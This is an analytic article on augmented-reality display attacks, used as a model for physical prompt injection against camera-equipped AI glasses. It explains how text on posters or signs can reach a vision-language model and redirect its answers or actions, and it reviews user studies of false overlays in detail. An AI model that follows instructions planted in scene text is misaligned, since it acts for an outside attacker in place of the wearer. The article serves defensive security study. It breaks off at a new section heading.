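# Augmented reality display attacks as a model for prompt injection through the physical scene against wearable AI assistants

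## How display attacks and scene text each reach the wearer

Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual content to a person's view of their real surroundings, such as an arrow on the pavement, a translation over a menu, or a label beside a machine part. Researchers also call it mixed reality, or extended reality (XR) when they include fully virtual worlds. Some AR devices have transparent lenses and draw on top of the wearer's direct view. Others use pass-through, which shows the wearer camera video of the room on a screen, with the virtual content added. In either design, virtual content that covers a real object or place is called an overlay.

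A wearable AI assistant is a pair of glasses or a headset that sends camera images to a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes both images and text as input. The model answers the wearer or acts on their behalf. Many of these glasses have no display and reply through small speakers in the frame.

Malicious software on an AR device can show the wearer something false, while an attacker can redirect the model in a wearable AI assistant by placing text where the camera will capture it. Security researchers have studied the AR problem for years but have studied text in front of smart glasses only since 2025, so the older lessons would be useful if they applied to the newer problem. Whether they do depends a good deal on how each attack gets from the attacker to the wearer.

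### The path of a false overlay

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose AR application displays safety information. The application has to find a traffic sign in the camera image, work out where the sign falls in the driver's view, and draw there. If it draws the wrong signal, through malice or a bug, the driver sees that signal where the real one should be, believes it, and slams on the brake. The sign itself is unaltered, and braking is a sensible response to the signal the driver saw.

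In a display attack, the attacker uses an AR device's output to change how the wearer perceives the physical world and so influence what the wearer decides and does, possibly to the point of physical harm. Cheng and colleagues call this a perceptual manipulation attack, a term they take from earlier work by Tseng and colleagues. The false content can be sound or touch as well as an image. An early taxonomy by Roesner and colleagues sorted AR threats by whether they concern a system's input, its access to data or its output, and display attacks belong under output. The device may be working exactly as its maker intended during the attack.

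Phishing pages and distracting pop-ups do something similar on a phone, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They treat AR separately because it is more immersive, citing studies of games that suggest a stronger sense of presence and stronger emotional responses. Another difference is that a phone user can look past the screen, whereas an AR overlay sits on the object it misrepresents, and the wearer of a pass-through headset can see that object directly only by taking the headset off.

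The last step, from seeing virtual content to acting on it, can happen without an attacker. Research on ordinary AR applications such as *Pokémon Go* has documented injuries and deaths among users, which Cheng and colleagues treat as precursors of deliberate attacks. These cases seem to be fair evidence that virtual content can affect how people move in the real world. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a player who walks into a road while chasing a virtual creature has not mistaken it for a real one.

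### The path of text in the scene

With a wearable AI assistant, the attack starts outside the device. In *Evil Vizier*, Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 95 papers on XR systems that include a language model and described how these systems generally handle a request. The wearer asks something aloud. The device converts the speech to text and, if the question calls for it, takes a camera image. The software often adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The model receives all of this and produces a response, which the device speaks or displays.

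If the image contains a poster, the model also receives the words on the poster. Its input then includes text from the developer, the wearer and whoever wrote the poster, but only the developer and the wearer are entitled to give it instructions. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

Early discussion of prompt injection mostly concerned people who typed adversarial instructions into a chatbot. Kai Greshake and colleagues first described the indirect form in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this form, the attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and an application later retrieves it and passes it to the model while doing a task for an innocent user. In physical prompt injection, the attacker puts the text on an object in the real scene, and a camera captures it.

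Text in the scene becomes prompt injection when the model treats it as an instruction and changes its answer or behavior to follow it. A poster with the wrong concert date is ordinary misinformation, which will mislead a VLM and a human reader alike. The wearer may find the two hard to tell apart, since both can produce a confident wrong answer.

A printed sign can have no effect until the camera captures it, so the timing of image capture matters. Zhang and colleagues distinguish reactive systems, which call the model when the user asks, from proactive ones, which call it in the background, either periodically or whenever a new object comes into view. They point out that proactive systems give an attacker more opportunities but make it difficult to know when a call occurs, while reactive systems call the model less often and give clearer signs that a call is under way. This matters most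 for malicious software that must act at the right moment. Text on a wall doesn't need to be timed, but with a reactive system the wearer must ask a question while facing the wall.

The two paths can also join when the assistant has a display, because its response may appear as an overlay. Text in the scene could then lead to false content in the wearer's view. Zhang and colleagues describe how a corrupted response could put a false menu on a misidentified object or produce unsafe navigation directions. Their title compares the assistant to a vizier, an adviser whom the ruler has no reason to doubt.

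### The glasses in December 2026

These devices have become common. EssilorLuxottica, which makes glasses with Meta, reported selling 7 million pairs of its AI glasses in 2025, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story carried by KSL. The story also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that smart-glasses shipments were 54% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

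On Meta's glasses, the wearer says a wake phrase and asks about the surroundings, or asks the assistant to look. According to Meta's help page, the glasses then send a photo to Meta's cloud, where the model processes it, and the answer comes back as audio. The assistant can translate or summarise text in view, and it can also act on that text, for instance by calling or messaging a phone number the wearer is looking at, or by scanning a QR code. In those cases the wearer gives the command but the number or code comes from the scene, so text in the street already determines part of what the assistant does. A maker could hardly prevent this without removing the feature, because using text from the scene is what makes it useful.

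Photos that the wearer only keeps take a different route. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget for *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* that captured media stays on the user's device unless the user chooses to share it, and that cloud storage is optional. A wearer who asks the assistant about the scene is choosing to send the picture.

On 12 November 2026, Google opened pre-orders for glasses it calls intelligent eyewear, with frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, engineering by Samsung and a 12-megapixel camera, according to the company's announcement, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026). Their assistant is Gemini, Google's family of models. The glasses will ship on 10 December in the United States and South Korea and work with iPhones and Android phones, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026).

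Gemini uses the camera only when the wearer tells it to. Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, held up an object and asked what it was, but Gemini could not identify it. Google's staff explained that the request had to include an explicit instruction to look. With that instruction, Gemini can translate foreign text, answer questions about objects and add events from posters or billboards to the wearer's calendar. The wearer can also ask it by voice to send a text message or dim the lights at home. An earlier company post, *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026), describes background tasks, such as preparing a coffee order in a delivery app, and leaves the final confirmation to the wearer.

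An assistant that can only describe a street can do harm only by misinforming somebody, but one that can also send messages, add calendar entries or assemble an order can do harm before the wearer has formed any belief. Google's confirmation step requires a person to approve a purchase. How much protection this gives depends on whether smaller actions get the same check and how carefully people listen to a confirmation while crossing a road.

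Google has also worked on privacy protections for its smart glasses, but these do not address physical prompt injection. Google's post *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction, indicator lights and encrypted data among the protections. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes an image, but cautions that this is so far a design intention which organisations should test for themselves. Face redaction has to leave signs and posters legible so that Gemini can translate them, which leaves an attacker's text legible too. Encryption protects data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or the cloud, but does not remove an attacker's words from it.

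Most smart glasses rely on cloud processing. The news site Cybernews examined seven brands (Meta, Rokid, RayNeo, INMO, Solos, Even Realities and Halliday) and found that none ran voice, translation or image analysis entirely on the device, according to Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026). *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), explains that the models need more computing power than the processors in a pair of glasses can provide, so the glasses do light work locally and leave the heavy reasoning to remote servers. An attacker with a printed sign needs no access to those servers, because the glasses send them the sign's text when the wearer asks a question. Cloud processing also helps defenders, because a company can change a model or add a filter centrally without waiting for owners to update their devices.

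Displays are much less uniform. Six of the twelve products whose specifications Yuan and colleagues list have a display. The original Ray-Ban Meta has none. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, from September 2025, shows an image to one eye, while glasses from Rokid, INMO and Snap show one to both. Google's first glasses are audio-only, and Brown reports that the company's display version will not ship in 2026 and has no firm launch window. Giret (2026) reports in *Meta Announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio and New VR Glasses* that Meta added audio-only glasses and a pair of VR glasses to its range in September 2026.

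A large share of the wearable AI assistants on sale have no display, so they cannot suffer a visual display attack. The AR research can apply to them only by analogy, with a spoken answer in place of the overlay.

### Four questions for comparing the cases

How well the analogy holds depends on the question being asked. The published cases can be compared on four questions: what access the attacker needs, what the attack alters, who could notice it, and what would stop it.

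In a display attack, the attacker generally has to control some of the software that draws on the display. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume in their threat model that a developer has unknowingly added a third-party library containing malicious code to an application. For physical prompt injection, the attacker needs a surface that the camera will see, and may not need any access to the device. That makes the attack easier to attempt but harder to target, since the attacker does not choose who walks past or what they ask the assistant.

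A display attack alters the wearer's view of the world, while physical prompt injection alters the model's answer or an action the model takes on the wearer's behalf. Physical prompt injection leaves the wearer's view unchanged, because the sign carrying the injected text is really there and the wearer can read it.

The two attacks also differ in who can notice them. Only the wearer sees a false overlay, and a passenger beside the braking driver sees an ordinary sign. Everyone can see text on a wall, but nobody nearby can see that a model has acted on it. Meta's phone app lets wearers review the request, image and response afterwards, so someone puzzled by an answer could go back and find the sign. According to Pogorelec, Google keeps camera images out of the user's Gemini history. That is better for bystanders' privacy, but it leaves the wearer no picture in that history to check a strange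 reply against.

An AR system can defend against display attacks by restricting what an application may draw and where. To defend against scene text, an assistant's maker can restrict which actions the model may take, or require the wearer's consent before it acts. Either might also use provenance, a record or visible mark of where content came from, to help the wearer tell a virtual sign from a real one or help the model tell the wearer's words from text on a poster.

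A lesson from display attacks can apply to one of these questions but not to another. If experiments show that people seldom doubt what an AR headset shows them, the same might well be true of a voice in the ear, which would help us judge who could notice a bad answer. But a rule that stops untrusted applications from drawing over traffic signs would not protect an assistant from instructions on a sheet of paper taped to a lamp post.

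Studies of prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was met under the study's own rule for counting. Often the goal is a particular output from the model, and no person takes part in the trial. Cheng and colleagues measured how people performed on tasks with and without false content in view. A high success rate against a model and a large drop in human performance are both cause for concern, but they measure different steps on the way to harm, and neither can be converted into the other.

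## False signals in a headset: the 2023 University of Washington study

The measurements of human performance come from an experiment that Cheng and colleagues ran at the University of Washington and presented at the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium. Other researchers had imagined attacks on people's perception or built prototypes of them, but almost none had watched how people behave during an AR attack and asked them what they thought was happening.

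### The term and the earlier work in virtual reality

The term "perceptual manipulation attack" is adapted from "virtual-physical perceptual manipulations", which Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022) used in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* for techniques that change how people perceive their own movements in order to nudge those movements. Designers of virtual reality (VR) mostly use these techniques for good reasons. In redirected walking, for example, the software rotates the virtual scene too slightly for the user to notice, which steers the user's path and makes a small room feel larger. Tseng and colleagues asked how someone could use these techniques to injure the user. The Washington group widened the definition to include effects on people's judgments and decisions as well as their movements.

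Tseng and colleagues held two workshops, in which eight researchers and designers invented 19 scenarios. Most of the attacks fell into two classes. A puppetry attack steers the user's walking or arm movements. A mismatching attack exploits a difference between a virtual object and its real counterpart, for example by adding a chair that isn't there or drawing a game enemy over a bystander. The false traffic signal in the driving example would be a mismatching attack. The team expected mismatching attacks to work in AR too, but thought puppetry would be harder on transparent lenses, because wearers can watch their own limbs. The scenarios were speculative, and the workshops could not show how likely they were. The team built two demonstration programs but did not try them on participants because of the risk of injury.

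By then there was already some evidence from real people. *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* (Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy, 2019) described an experiment with 64 volunteers who believed they were only there to play VR games. During play, the software slowly shifted the virtual world towards a spot 1.9 metres in front of the player. Fifty-six players followed it there without noticing anything unusual. Thirteen players discovered where they were when they bumped into a wall.

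In four games that gave players a reason to stay near the centre of the virtual world, 51 of 54 reached the spot unaware, but in a fifth game without that incentive, only 5 of 10 did. Experience with VR seems to have offered no protection, since players with and without it took about three minutes on average to reach the spot. The two averages are close, although Casey and colleagues misread their p-value of 0.919 as a 91.9% probability that the two groups were alike.

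Those players could not see the room around them. An AR wearer can, so the real scene might correct a false signal. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this, because their participants could usually see the true and false signals at the same time.

The study is also a chapter of Cheng's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Safer Augmented Reality* (2025). Cheng classifies perceptual manipulation as an interaction risk because it targets the person, and reserves the "output" category for attacks between pieces of software, such as a hidden advertisement that captures a click meant for something else. Both kinds of attack would be output problems under the older taxonomy by Roesner and colleagues.

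### A real monitor with virtual content in front of it

Participants used an ordinary computer monitor and a mouse while wearing an Oculus Quest 2, a VR headset. The researchers had taped a stereo camera to the headset, so participants saw the monitor as live video. One program controlled what the monitor displayed, recorded the clicks and triggered the virtual content at set points in the task. A QR code on the monitor let the software find the screen in the video and draw the virtual content in the right place.

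The researchers told participants that the study was about how wearing a headset affects performance, and did not mention security until the debriefing. In the first two tasks, each person completed a training round without the headset, a benchmark round with the headset but no virtual content, and then an attack round. Nobody told participants what the virtual content was or what to do about it.

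The 21 participants were between 20 and 28 years old, and most worked in technology. The researchers recruited them through a university department's Slack and personal contacts. Cheng and colleagues warn against generalising from this group and make no causal claims. Young technical people may be harder to fool than most, though this can't be tested with the study's data.

### Reacting to a false green box

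The first task tested reaction time. A red box appeared on the monitor, and participants had to click as soon as it turned green. Each round had eight levels, and the box turned green once in each. On four levels of the attack round, the headset also displayed a virtual box. The researchers made this box partly transparent and offset it slightly so that participants could still see the real one.

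Cheng and colleagues counted clicks that came before the real box turned green and slow clicks, defined as those more than two standard deviations from the group's average in the benchmark round. They call the slow clicks "significantly" slower only in that sense and report no significance tests.

| Virtual content | Clicked too early | Slow, among valid clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Green box while the real box was red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
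| Red box while the real box was red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Green box as the real box turned green | Not applicable | 14 of 21 |
| Red box as the real box turned green | Not applicable | 16 of 21 |
| None, during the attack round | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| None, during the benchmark round | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

Nobody clicked early in the benchmark round, but 15 of 21 participants did when shown a false green box, even though the real red one was still visible. Surprise alone may explain some of those clicks, since six people also clicked early when the virtual box was red and matched the real one. The higher count for the green box suggests that the false colour mattered too. But every participant saw the false green box first and had seen other virtual boxes by the time the matching red one appeared, and what they learned along the way could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

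The delays are harder to attribute to deception. A virtual green box that agreed with the real one slowed 14 people, and a virtual red box that contradicted it slowed 16. Most of the slowing therefore seems to come from something unexpected suddenly appearing, whether or not it is false. A few people took more than two seconds to click, which means they waited until the virtual box had disappeared.

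The benchmark round contained no AR content, so the study cannot separate the effect of malicious content from the effect of any content that appears during a task. Cheng and colleagues chose this baseline because designers could make harmless content in many ways, and harmless content can mislead people by accident. They leave a comparison with harmless content to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the early clicks are better evidence of manipulation than the delays.

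Participants also slowed down when no attack was running. In the attack round, 33 of the 84 clicks (39%) on levels without virtual content were slow, compared with 10 of 168 (6%) in the benchmark round. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as caution left over from earlier attacks. The total of 84 includes the first level, which came before any attack, so the individual levels are a better measure of an after-effect. At level 4, after two attacks, nearly half the participants were markedly slower than the benchmark average, and a similar number were slower at level 7, after all four.

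If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a driver who has learned to distrust the display might hesitate at a genuine signal, so an attacker could do harm without fooling anyone at that moment. Cheng and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other tasks that need quick reactions, but they tested only seated people clicking a mouse.

### Ringtones and playing cards

In the second task, participants watched a sequence of flashing buttons and then clicked them from memory. The sequences grew longer with each level. During levels 2 and 4 of the attack round, the headset played notification sounds or ringtones in spatial audio, so they seemed to come from somewhere in the room.

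Twelve people failed at level 4 in the attack round, compared with two in the benchmark round. Practice should have made the later round easier, so the sounds are the most likely cause, though tiredness may have contributed. Most people got past level 2 despite the noise, perhaps because they had to remember only two buttons. Cheng and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which sound they played at which level, so the results do not show whether one was more disruptive than the other.

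The sounds are the closest the study comes to testing an attack on smart glasses that have speakers but no display. The resemblance is limited because the sounds carried no message. They could distract a person but could not make anyone believe a false answer, which is what an attacker would want from a talking assistant.

The third task secretly tested participants' awareness of their surroundings. Participants counted the red cards in a series of 28 virtual playing cards, each shown for one second. Fifteen seconds in, the real monitor behind the cards displayed an instruction to raise a hand immediately. The message then became steadily harder to miss as the background changed colour, the text grew as large as possible, and finally the screen flashed. The task was modelled on a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which many people absorbed in a demanding task failed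 to notice a gorilla.

Two of the 21 participants raised a hand straight away, and six more did so as the message became more conspicuous. The other 13 responded only after the cards had gone.

From the sixth participant onwards, the researchers advised people beforehand to stay aware of their real surroundings. Cheng and colleagues think this helped slightly, but the results are weak evidence for that. Six of the 16 people who received the advice responded before the cards disappeared, as did two of the five who didn't receive it. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

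The card task had no round without an attack, since that would have revealed the message, so the study did not measure a change in performance. It is also doubtful that the cards deceived participants much. They missed the message while doing what the researchers had asked, and one said she couldn't do both and had picked the cards. The result is a warning about AR and attention that would apply equally to badly designed and malicious applications.

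### How participants explained it and tried to cope

The researchers interviewed participants before revealing the purpose of the study. They lost one recording, which left 20 accounts. Fourteen of the 20 at first took the virtual boxes or sounds for glitches, and one compared them to those in VR games. Others thought the content was there to help, and one wondered whether the beeps were a hint. Seven initially took the sounds for real ones, including one who thought somebody's phone was ringing. Another participant kept clicking on the false green box because it seemed broken.

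Participants could give more than one explanation. Ten guessed that the researchers had caused the effects deliberately. Two worked out the study's full purpose, but the attacks still affected them.

Participants in a laboratory are more likely to assume an innocent explanation because they tend to trust researchers, and some of these participants already knew the team. Even so, Cheng and colleagues argue that glitches are common enough in AR for a real attack to pass as one, and a 2026 study with Apple's Vision Pro headset adds evidence that wearers do not suspect an attacker. Users of a wearable AI assistant could miss an attack in the same way, because they know that language models make mistakes and could take a strange answer for an ordinary error.

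Participants who did not suspect an attack still found ways to cope. Eight of the 20 tried to filter out the virtual content and concentrate on what was behind it. Some got used to the interruptions and recovered more quickly. Two people instinctively tried to swat the false green box away. Cheng and colleagues propose several platform defences, including a headset that recognises this gesture and offers to remove the content.

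These improvised defences had drawbacks. Filtering out the boxes took mental effort and made people more cautious, which fits the slow clicks on levels without an attack. One participant noticed that a virtual green box appeared in time with the real one, and decided that he could click whenever he saw a virtual box. His strategy failed when a red one appeared and he clicked on that too.

Cheng and colleagues expect that attackers could exploit such habits by changing tactics over time. They also ask whether regular exercises could "inoculate" people against manipulative content. If so, the exercises would probably have to vary widely, because a rule that works against one attack can produce the wrong response to another.

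## Virtual objects taken for real ones: the 2026 Apple Vision Pro study

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment could usually see the real box as well as the false one. A more convincing attack would add a virtual object that the wearer mistakes for part of the room. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro, a pass-through headset on general sale, and presented the results in *Is It Real?* at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security that August. Participants built with blocks, tidied a desk, chose between products and walked between stations while the apps helping them also placed false objects in their view.

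### Adding objects and disguising them

The team began with three workshops in which 12 security and AR design researchers came up with 36 attack scenarios. Twenty-nine relied on confusion about a particular object, and Wang and colleagues sorted these into injection attacks and overlay attacks.

An injection attack adds a virtual object to the scene. The object can be a copy of something already there, such as a toy brick, or something new, such as a false exit sign. An overlay attack instead changes how a real object looks. It can change what the object seems to be, as when virtual flowers make a waste bin look like a flowerpot, or only its apparent attributes, as when a false stain makes a product less appealing.

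The formal definition uses a function $\pi$ that matches each object the wearer perceives to its physical counterpart. In an injection attack, at least one perceived object $o$ has no counterpart, so $\pi(o) = \emptyset$. In an overlay attack, every perceived object has a counterpart, but differs from it in type or attributes.

Some cases are hard to place in the taxonomy. One of the study's overlays put virtual pens and scissors in a real cup to make it look like a pen holder. The pens and scissors have no physical counterparts, so they are injected objects under the formal definition. The paper also lists a scenario with virtual food on a laptop as a copied object in one table and as a disguise in another. The taxonomy seems more useful for describing an attacker's goal than for classifying every piece of virtual content.

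The experts proposed 14 scenarios with new objects and 10 with altered attributes, but only three with copies and two with a changed type. These were the ideas that came to mind in a workshop, and the experiment later found copies and disguises very effective.

### An app that knows where things are

In the threat model, the attacker controls part of an AR app that the wearer has installed and trusts. The malicious code might come through a third-party library, as Zhang and colleagues also assumed, the app's servers, or a flaw in the platform. The app can read the positions of surfaces and tracked objects, draw virtual content anywhere in the scene, and react when the wearer's hand reaches that content.

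None of the four attacks needs raw camera frames, because an app that knows where the table is can place a false object convincingly. A platform that keeps camera images away from apps may therefore protect people's privacy without preventing any of these attacks.

Wang and colleagues wrote the compromised apps themselves, modelled the copied blocks in advance and aligned them with the table by hand, so they did not carry out an attack from start to finish. The experiment is evidence of what people do once false content is in view, but it provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could get it there.

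### Four tasks, four definitions of success

The participants came from a university mailing list, and 19 of them had used an XR device no more than five times. The researchers told the participants they were evaluating AR assistance apps. Everyone practised for about ten minutes without any attack and then spent about 25 minutes on the tasks.

In the building task, the app displayed a model to copy and added three virtual duplicates of the real blocks. When a participant touched a duplicate, the duplicate disappeared and a ten-second video advertisement began. In the desk task, participants worked through a list of chores that required a waste bin, a cup and a file tray, all of which the app had disguised. In the shopping task, they chose between pairs of physically identical products. The app put an attractive design on the more expensive item and an unattractive one on the cheaper item.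 Between tasks, participants followed virtual arrows on the floor and came across a virtual wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes.

| Task | False content | What counted as success | Participants, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Copies of real blocks | Touching a copy | 26, of whom 22 took a copy for a real block |
| Tidying | Bin as flowerpot | Giving up the chore because the bin seemed to be missing | 22 |
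| Tidying | Cup as pen holder | The same, for the cup | 17 |
| Tidying | File tray as fruit basket | The same, for the tray | 7 |
| Shopping | Logos on T-shirts | A choice or stated reason that depended on the logo | 22 |
| Shopping | Patterns on notebooks | The same, for the pattern | 23 |
| Shopping | Slogans on canvas bags | The same, for the slogan | 22 |
| Walking | Virtual obstacles | A detour around at least one obstacle | 23, of whom 3 took an obstacle for a real one |

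Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these percentages measure different things. The 100% is for the blocks, where any touch counted as a success. Four participants touched copies only out of curiosity or to check them. If success meant mistaking a virtual object for a real one, the rate would be 85% for the blocks and 12% for the obstacles. The reported range also leaves out the cup (65%) and the file tray (27%).

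The shopping figures also overstate the attacker's success. The attacker wanted people to choose the more expensive item, but the researchers counted anyone whose choice or reasoning depended on the overlay. Of the 22 people influenced by the T-shirt logos, 19 favoured the more expensive shirt, so the attacker achieved this aim with 73% of participants.

The study also had no round without an attack. The researchers argue that the baselines are obvious, since nobody would give up on a bin in plain sight or walk around an empty patch of floor, and people would split about evenly between identical products. That is reasonable for the bin and the floor but less convincing for the products, because their prices differed and a shopper offered two identical notebooks would presumably take the cheaper one. The overlays may therefore have influenced choices more than a comparison with an even split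 suggests. But nobody was spending real money, so price may have mattered less than it would in a shop.

Like the 2023 study, this one had no comparison with harmless virtual content. Some people might make the same detour around a virtual table that a well-meaning designer put there.

### Acting on objects known to be virtual

Twenty of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle knew that it was virtual. One worried that it might be hiding something real, and others saw little reason not to step aside. Both responses were reasonable, because a virtual table in a pass-through headset does hide whatever is behind it, and avoiding it takes only a step or two.

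There was already some evidence that people adjust their movements to virtual obstacles. In *Avoiding 3D Obstacles in Mixed Reality*, Coolen, Beek and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people wearing a Microsoft HoloLens to step over real and virtual obstacles. Participants adjusted their steps to the size of the virtual obstacles much as they did with real ones, although some moved differently. But because they were asked to step over the obstacles, the experiment could not show whether people would avoid them unprompted.

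In the shopping task, many participants recognised the designs as virtual and still based their choices on them. One said that even a fake pattern gave "a psychological boost". Wang and colleagues conclude that an attractive appearance can outweigh doubts about authenticity, though they want this tested with real purchases.

Recognising virtual objects at the desk helped people in one case and misled them in another. Most realised that the fruit in the file tray was virtual and worked out that there was a real container underneath, so only seven gave up on it. With the bin, 11 people recognised that the flowers were virtual and so assumed the whole flowerpot was too, never considering that there might be a real object under the flowers.

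This finding matters for the comparison with scene text because many proposed defences are meant to help people tell what is virtual. A wearer can know that an object is virtual without knowing whether it is accurate or who put it there. The arrows on the floor were also virtual, and participants were right to follow them. If the provenance marks that Wang and colleagues recommend only separated virtual from real, the helpful arrows and the false obstacles would get the same mark. A label on scene text could have the same limitation, because knowing that words came from a poster is not enough to decide whether to act on them.

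People also act on recognised fakes outside AR. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a fabricated confession, some after a warning that the video was fake. In the second, participants rated a fictional official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 for people who saw the fake without a warning, 0.62 for those warned that this particular video was fake, and −0.29 for a control group who saw a version in which background noise obscured the confession.

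The warning removed well over half of the video's influence but not all of it, and some of the people who still relied on the video believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the official was fictional, so participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story they had to judge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* adds a larger experiment in which warnings made people rate a deepfake as more likely to be fake and less reliable. Labels clearly have an effect, but it is uncertain whether that effect is large enough when a person has to act immediately.

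### What the theory of deception had expected

The year before, in *SoK*, Teymourian, Webb and colleagues (2025) had called for experiments like this one. Their paper is a systematisation of knowledge, a type of security paper that organises existing research, and draws on 80 articles about AR security, information theory and human cognition. It uses a model of deception with four strategies. Degradation weakens information or hides it in noise, denial cuts off access to it, corruption supplies a convincing fake, and subversion changes how the victim interprets what they receive.

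The paper describes degradation and denial with Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel, $C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N_A + N_E}\right)$. Here $C$ is the amount of information per second that can reach the wearer, $W$ is the bandwidth and $S$ is the strength of the signal. $N_A$ is noise from the attacker, and $N_E$ is noise from the surroundings and the device. For example, an attacker can lower $C$ by flooding the display with clutter or blocking part of it.

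For corruption and subversion, which do not depend on reducing capacity, Teymourian and colleagues measure mimicry as $M = 1 - D$, where $D$ is the difference between the attacker's message and a genuine one. They expect that $M$ must stay close to 1 in a subversion attack, because repeated exposure gives the wearer more chances to notice. More generally, they assume that covert attacks usually fail if detected.

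The copied blocks fit this account well, since most participants could not tell them from real ones. But people recognised the obstacles and product designs as virtual and still changed their behaviour, so close mimicry was not necessary and the account does not fit these cases. A theory of display attacks would also have to explain how people respond to content they know is virtual.

Teymourian and colleagues used expert judgement to rate how strongly each type of attack affects perception and attention, and they called for experiments to check those ratings. Wang and colleagues turned the seven rating questions into a questionnaire for their participants, but this seems a poor way to measure deception. The original questions were about how difficult an attack makes tasks such as interpreting a scene correctly, and someone who has been completely fooled may have found the scene easy to interpret.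 The counts of what participants did are a better response to the call for experiments.

### Bugs, advertisements and the experimenters

No participant's first explanation for the strange events was an attack. The paper breaks down 16 first explanations for the advertisements. Seven people suspected a bug, seven thought the advertisements were part of the experiment, one thought they were there because the app was free, and one took them for a sponsor's joke. By the end, 19 of the 26 participants had worked out that touching virtual blocks triggered the advertisements.

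The seven who named the experiment as the cause were right, so it is a little unfair to count them as having missed an attack. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that telling participants they were evaluating apps may have encouraged them to think of bugs and design choices.

Still, the result agrees with the 2023 study, in which most participants at first took the false content for glitches. The two teams used different headsets and very different tasks, though both worked in a laboratory. A person at home could not attribute false content to an experimenter, and might blame the app or become suspicious sooner. One participant had not known before the study that AR could have security risks, which suggests that the laboratory setting is only part of the explanation.

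A wearer who blames the model for an AI assistant's strange answer would likewise have no reason to look for a sign on the wall or report it, though neither study tested spoken answers.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the most dangerous attacks feel the best to use. Participants rated the shopping and walking apps as more plausible and easier to use than the building and desk apps, with usability scores of about 80 out of 100 for the first two and about 70 for the others. But the link between these ratings and the attacks' success is weak. The shopping and walking attacks affected 22 or 23 people each, while the copied blocks and the disguised bin each deceived or stopped 22, and a difference of one person is too small to support a general rule. A high plausibility rating also does not mean that an attack went undetected, since most of the people who avoided the obstacles knew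 they were virtual.

### Touch as a check

Participants found touch more reliable than sight for deciding whether an object was real, because a hand passes through a virtual block however realistic it looks. They also looked for odd shadows, mismatched colours, blurred edges and patterns that drifted, but these clues often failed when an overlay followed the surface of a real object. The headset's camera video made real objects look slightly unreal too, which made it harder to judge virtual objects by comparison.

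When people are unsure, they tend to trust touch even when it is less accurate than sight. In *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision* (Fairhurst, Travers and colleagues, 2018), 23 people judged the lengths of two bars in an optical illusion, once by looking and once by feeling. They were more accurate by sight, but when the lengths were hard to tell apart, they were more confident by touch. The result suggests that people would also trust touch too much for other questions, such as whether a real product carries a genuine logo. It does not count against touch as a test of whether an object exists, because feeling whether something is there is easier than estimating its length.

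Participants in the building task could not safely touch a block to check whether it was real, because touching a copied block started the advertisement, even if they were only testing it. Touch also cannot verify spoken answers or anything out of reach, such as the traffic sign in Cheng and colleagues' driving example.

People do not always check whether a virtual object is real, even when they easily could. Wiesing, Comadran and Slater (2025), in *Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, put 49 people in VR, where a virtual experimenter invited them to sit on a chair. A fifth of them sat down without checking that a real chair was there. The virtual experimenter also put a tablet in a drawer, and when participants visited the corresponding real room a week later, 45% expected to find a tablet there. Someone who correctly identifies an object as virtual might still remember it as real later.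 Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, call this kind of memory error source confusion and propose a way to test whether visual cues in AR can reduce it.

### Replacing the whole room

All four attacks in the Vision Pro study left most of the real scene in view, so participants could compare the false objects with it. A pass-through headset can leave less of it in view. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) describes a system that switches from live camera video to a 3D reconstruction of the same room. While the wearer sees the reconstruction, the software can use VR techniques such as redirected walking, and then it switches back to the live video.

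None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. The researchers then revealed that a manipulation had taken place and ran the system again, but participants still could not detect the switch because they had no visible difference to look for.

Wombacher and colleagues developed the technique, which requires a reconstruction of the room, to make these manipulations possible in AR, not as an attack. It still shows that the protection Tseng and colleagues expected from transparent lenses does not extend to pass-through headsets, where software can replace the wearer's whole view of the room. The wearer might not notice the change by touch either if the reconstruction matches the room, because their hand would meet a real desk where the headset displays one.

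## Altered words and signs in an augmented view

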